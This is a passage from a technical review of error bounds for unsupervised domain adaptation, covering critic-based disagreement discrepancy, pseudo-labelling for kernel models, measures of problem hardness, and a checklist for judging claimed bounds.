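| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

Coverage is lower after domain-adversarial training because the training limits the discrepancy a critic can reach. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be turned into a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 on an even mix of the two domains. If training ensures that no such classifier exceeds 60% accuracy, no critic can exceed a discrepancy of 20 points, however large the true error is. The stable domain classifier h has the same weakness, so it should use raw inputs or features from a network not trained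 to hide the domain.

The assumption is equivalent to the conclusion apart from the sampling terms, so the evidence for it is the record in the table. Using a critic also catches some failures that stability misses. For the colour classifier, a critic that reads the digit's shape disagrees on 5% of the source and 50% of the target, which gives the correct limit of 50% before the sampling term. The critic needs features that still contain the shape, and the logits of a classifier that sees only colour don't contain it.

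The method can fail when labels change between the source and the target. In the motorcycle example, if half of the source vehicles are motorcycles, a critic that labels all motorcycles as persons disagrees with the classifier on 45% of the target and 25% of the source. Its discrepancy is therefore 20 points, while the true error is 45%. Only a critic that distinguishes source motorcycles from target ones would get closer to the true error.

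### Pseudo-labels under overlap

*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) gives a guarantee that uses neither stability nor connected classes. It covers kernel models, such as kernel logistic regression, which score an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. It assumes that the target inputs lie where source inputs can also occur, that a given input has the same label probabilities in both domains, and that a model of the chosen kind describes these probabilities exactly.

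The method uses pseudo-labels to choose a model, not to train one.

1. Split the labelled source data in half.
2. On the first half, train candidate models with different penalties on large weights.
3. On the second half, train a separate model with a very small penalty.
4. Use that model's predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels for the target inputs, without rounding them to 0 or 1.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest loss on these pseudo-labels.

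The small penalty in step 3 makes the pseudo-labels noisy but keeps their bias low. Averaging the comparison over many target inputs largely cancels the noise but would not remove bias.

The guarantee depends on an effective sample size n_eff, roughly the number of labelled target inputs that would be as useful as the n labelled source inputs. If no input is more than B times as probable in the target as in the source, n_eff is at least n/B. With 10,000 source labels and B = 1.8, the shift ratio of the original vehicle example, it is at least 5,556. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess loss over the true model is at most

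n_eff^(−2s/(2s + 1)) + 1/n_T,

where s is at least 1 and larger for smoother kernels. At s = 1, the first term is 0.002 for n_eff = 10,000 and 0.046 for n_eff = 100. An effective size of about 100 can result when 10,000 source inputs spread evenly over an interval and the target sits at a single point.

The formula describes how fast the loss falls, but it cannot give a numerical guarantee because its constants are unknown. It also bounds the logarithmic loss of the predicted probabilities rather than the error rate. It does not cover the Labradors if no source input resembles them, and Weill and Wang state that it does not cover label rules that change between domains. It suits problems where the source and target domains overlap well and a kernel model is plausible, even if the classes touch.

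### How hard a problem is for any method

Sometimes no method can do well, which is reason enough to doubt a low claimed bound. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) study the average case, assuming a known probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling. The observed data rule out some labellings and determine the probabilities of the rest. The best method then gives each target input its most probable label.

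Their measure of hardness, U, is the average uncertainty about a target input's label that remains after seeing the data, in bits. With two classes, every method has an average error over the remaining labellings of at least

U²/4 + e²,

where e is the average error of the best method. With k > 2 classes, the limit is (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1).

For example, suppose source inputs lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, and target inputs lie between −1 and 1. The true label changes at a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere in the target range. The source labels give no information about where it is, so the best guess for the threshold is 0, with an average error of 25%. U is 0.72, and the formula gives a lower limit of 19%. Separation fails because the classes touch inside the target, and this failure reflects a real lack of information.

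The distance between domains can be a poor guide to how hard adaptation is. In another example, inputs lie on a circle, the boundary is a straight line through its centre, and the source covers a quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, each target point has the opposite label to the source point across from it, so the source labels determine all the target labels. If the target is an adjacent quarter, the best method can still have an average error of 25%, although the target is closer. To calculate U, Dong and colleagues need the distribution over possible problems, which practitioners rarely know. But even without exact probabilities, it is useful to ask which labellings remain plausible and how much they differ on the target.

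### A checklist for judging a claimed bound

The checks are listed roughly in order of effort, easiest first. If a bound fails an early check, it needs repair before the later ones are worth running.

1. **Find out what the number limits.** It may be the error of this classifier, of an ideal student that training did not reach, or of an even mix of domains. A limit on the mix has to be doubled to cover the target.
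2. **Look for the link to true labels.** If the conditions would also allow a classifier that always gives the same answer, the bound is incomplete.
3. **Compare the neighbourhoods.** The instability, separation and expansion conditions must use compatible definitions. Stability under small pixel changes cannot be combined with expansion under heavy cropping.
4. **Check how R(g) was measured.** It should be an upper estimate from held-out inputs in the domain that the theorem names. An attack that found few label changes, or a low training loss, is not enough.
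5. **Vary the assumed constants.** In the direct count for several classes, lowering c from 2 to 1.2 raises the multiplier from 3 to 11. If a small change like this makes the bound useless, the claim needs strong evidence for that constant.
6. **Search for gaps.** Train the stable domain classifier and examine any target group that it singles out.
7. **Change the features that might mislead.** Vary colour, background or recording equipment, and measure instability again.
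8. **Train a critic.** If the disagreement discrepancy gives a much higher limit than the claimed one, the target inputs on which critic and classifier disagree are good candidates for labelling.
9. **Label some target inputs.** Take some at random and some from the suspicious groups, and use only the random ones to test the overall error. Refuting a bound can take few labels. If the error were really at most 1.8%, as in the Labrador example, three or more mistakes among 20 random inputs would have a probability of about 0.5%. With a true error of 20%, that probability is 79%.
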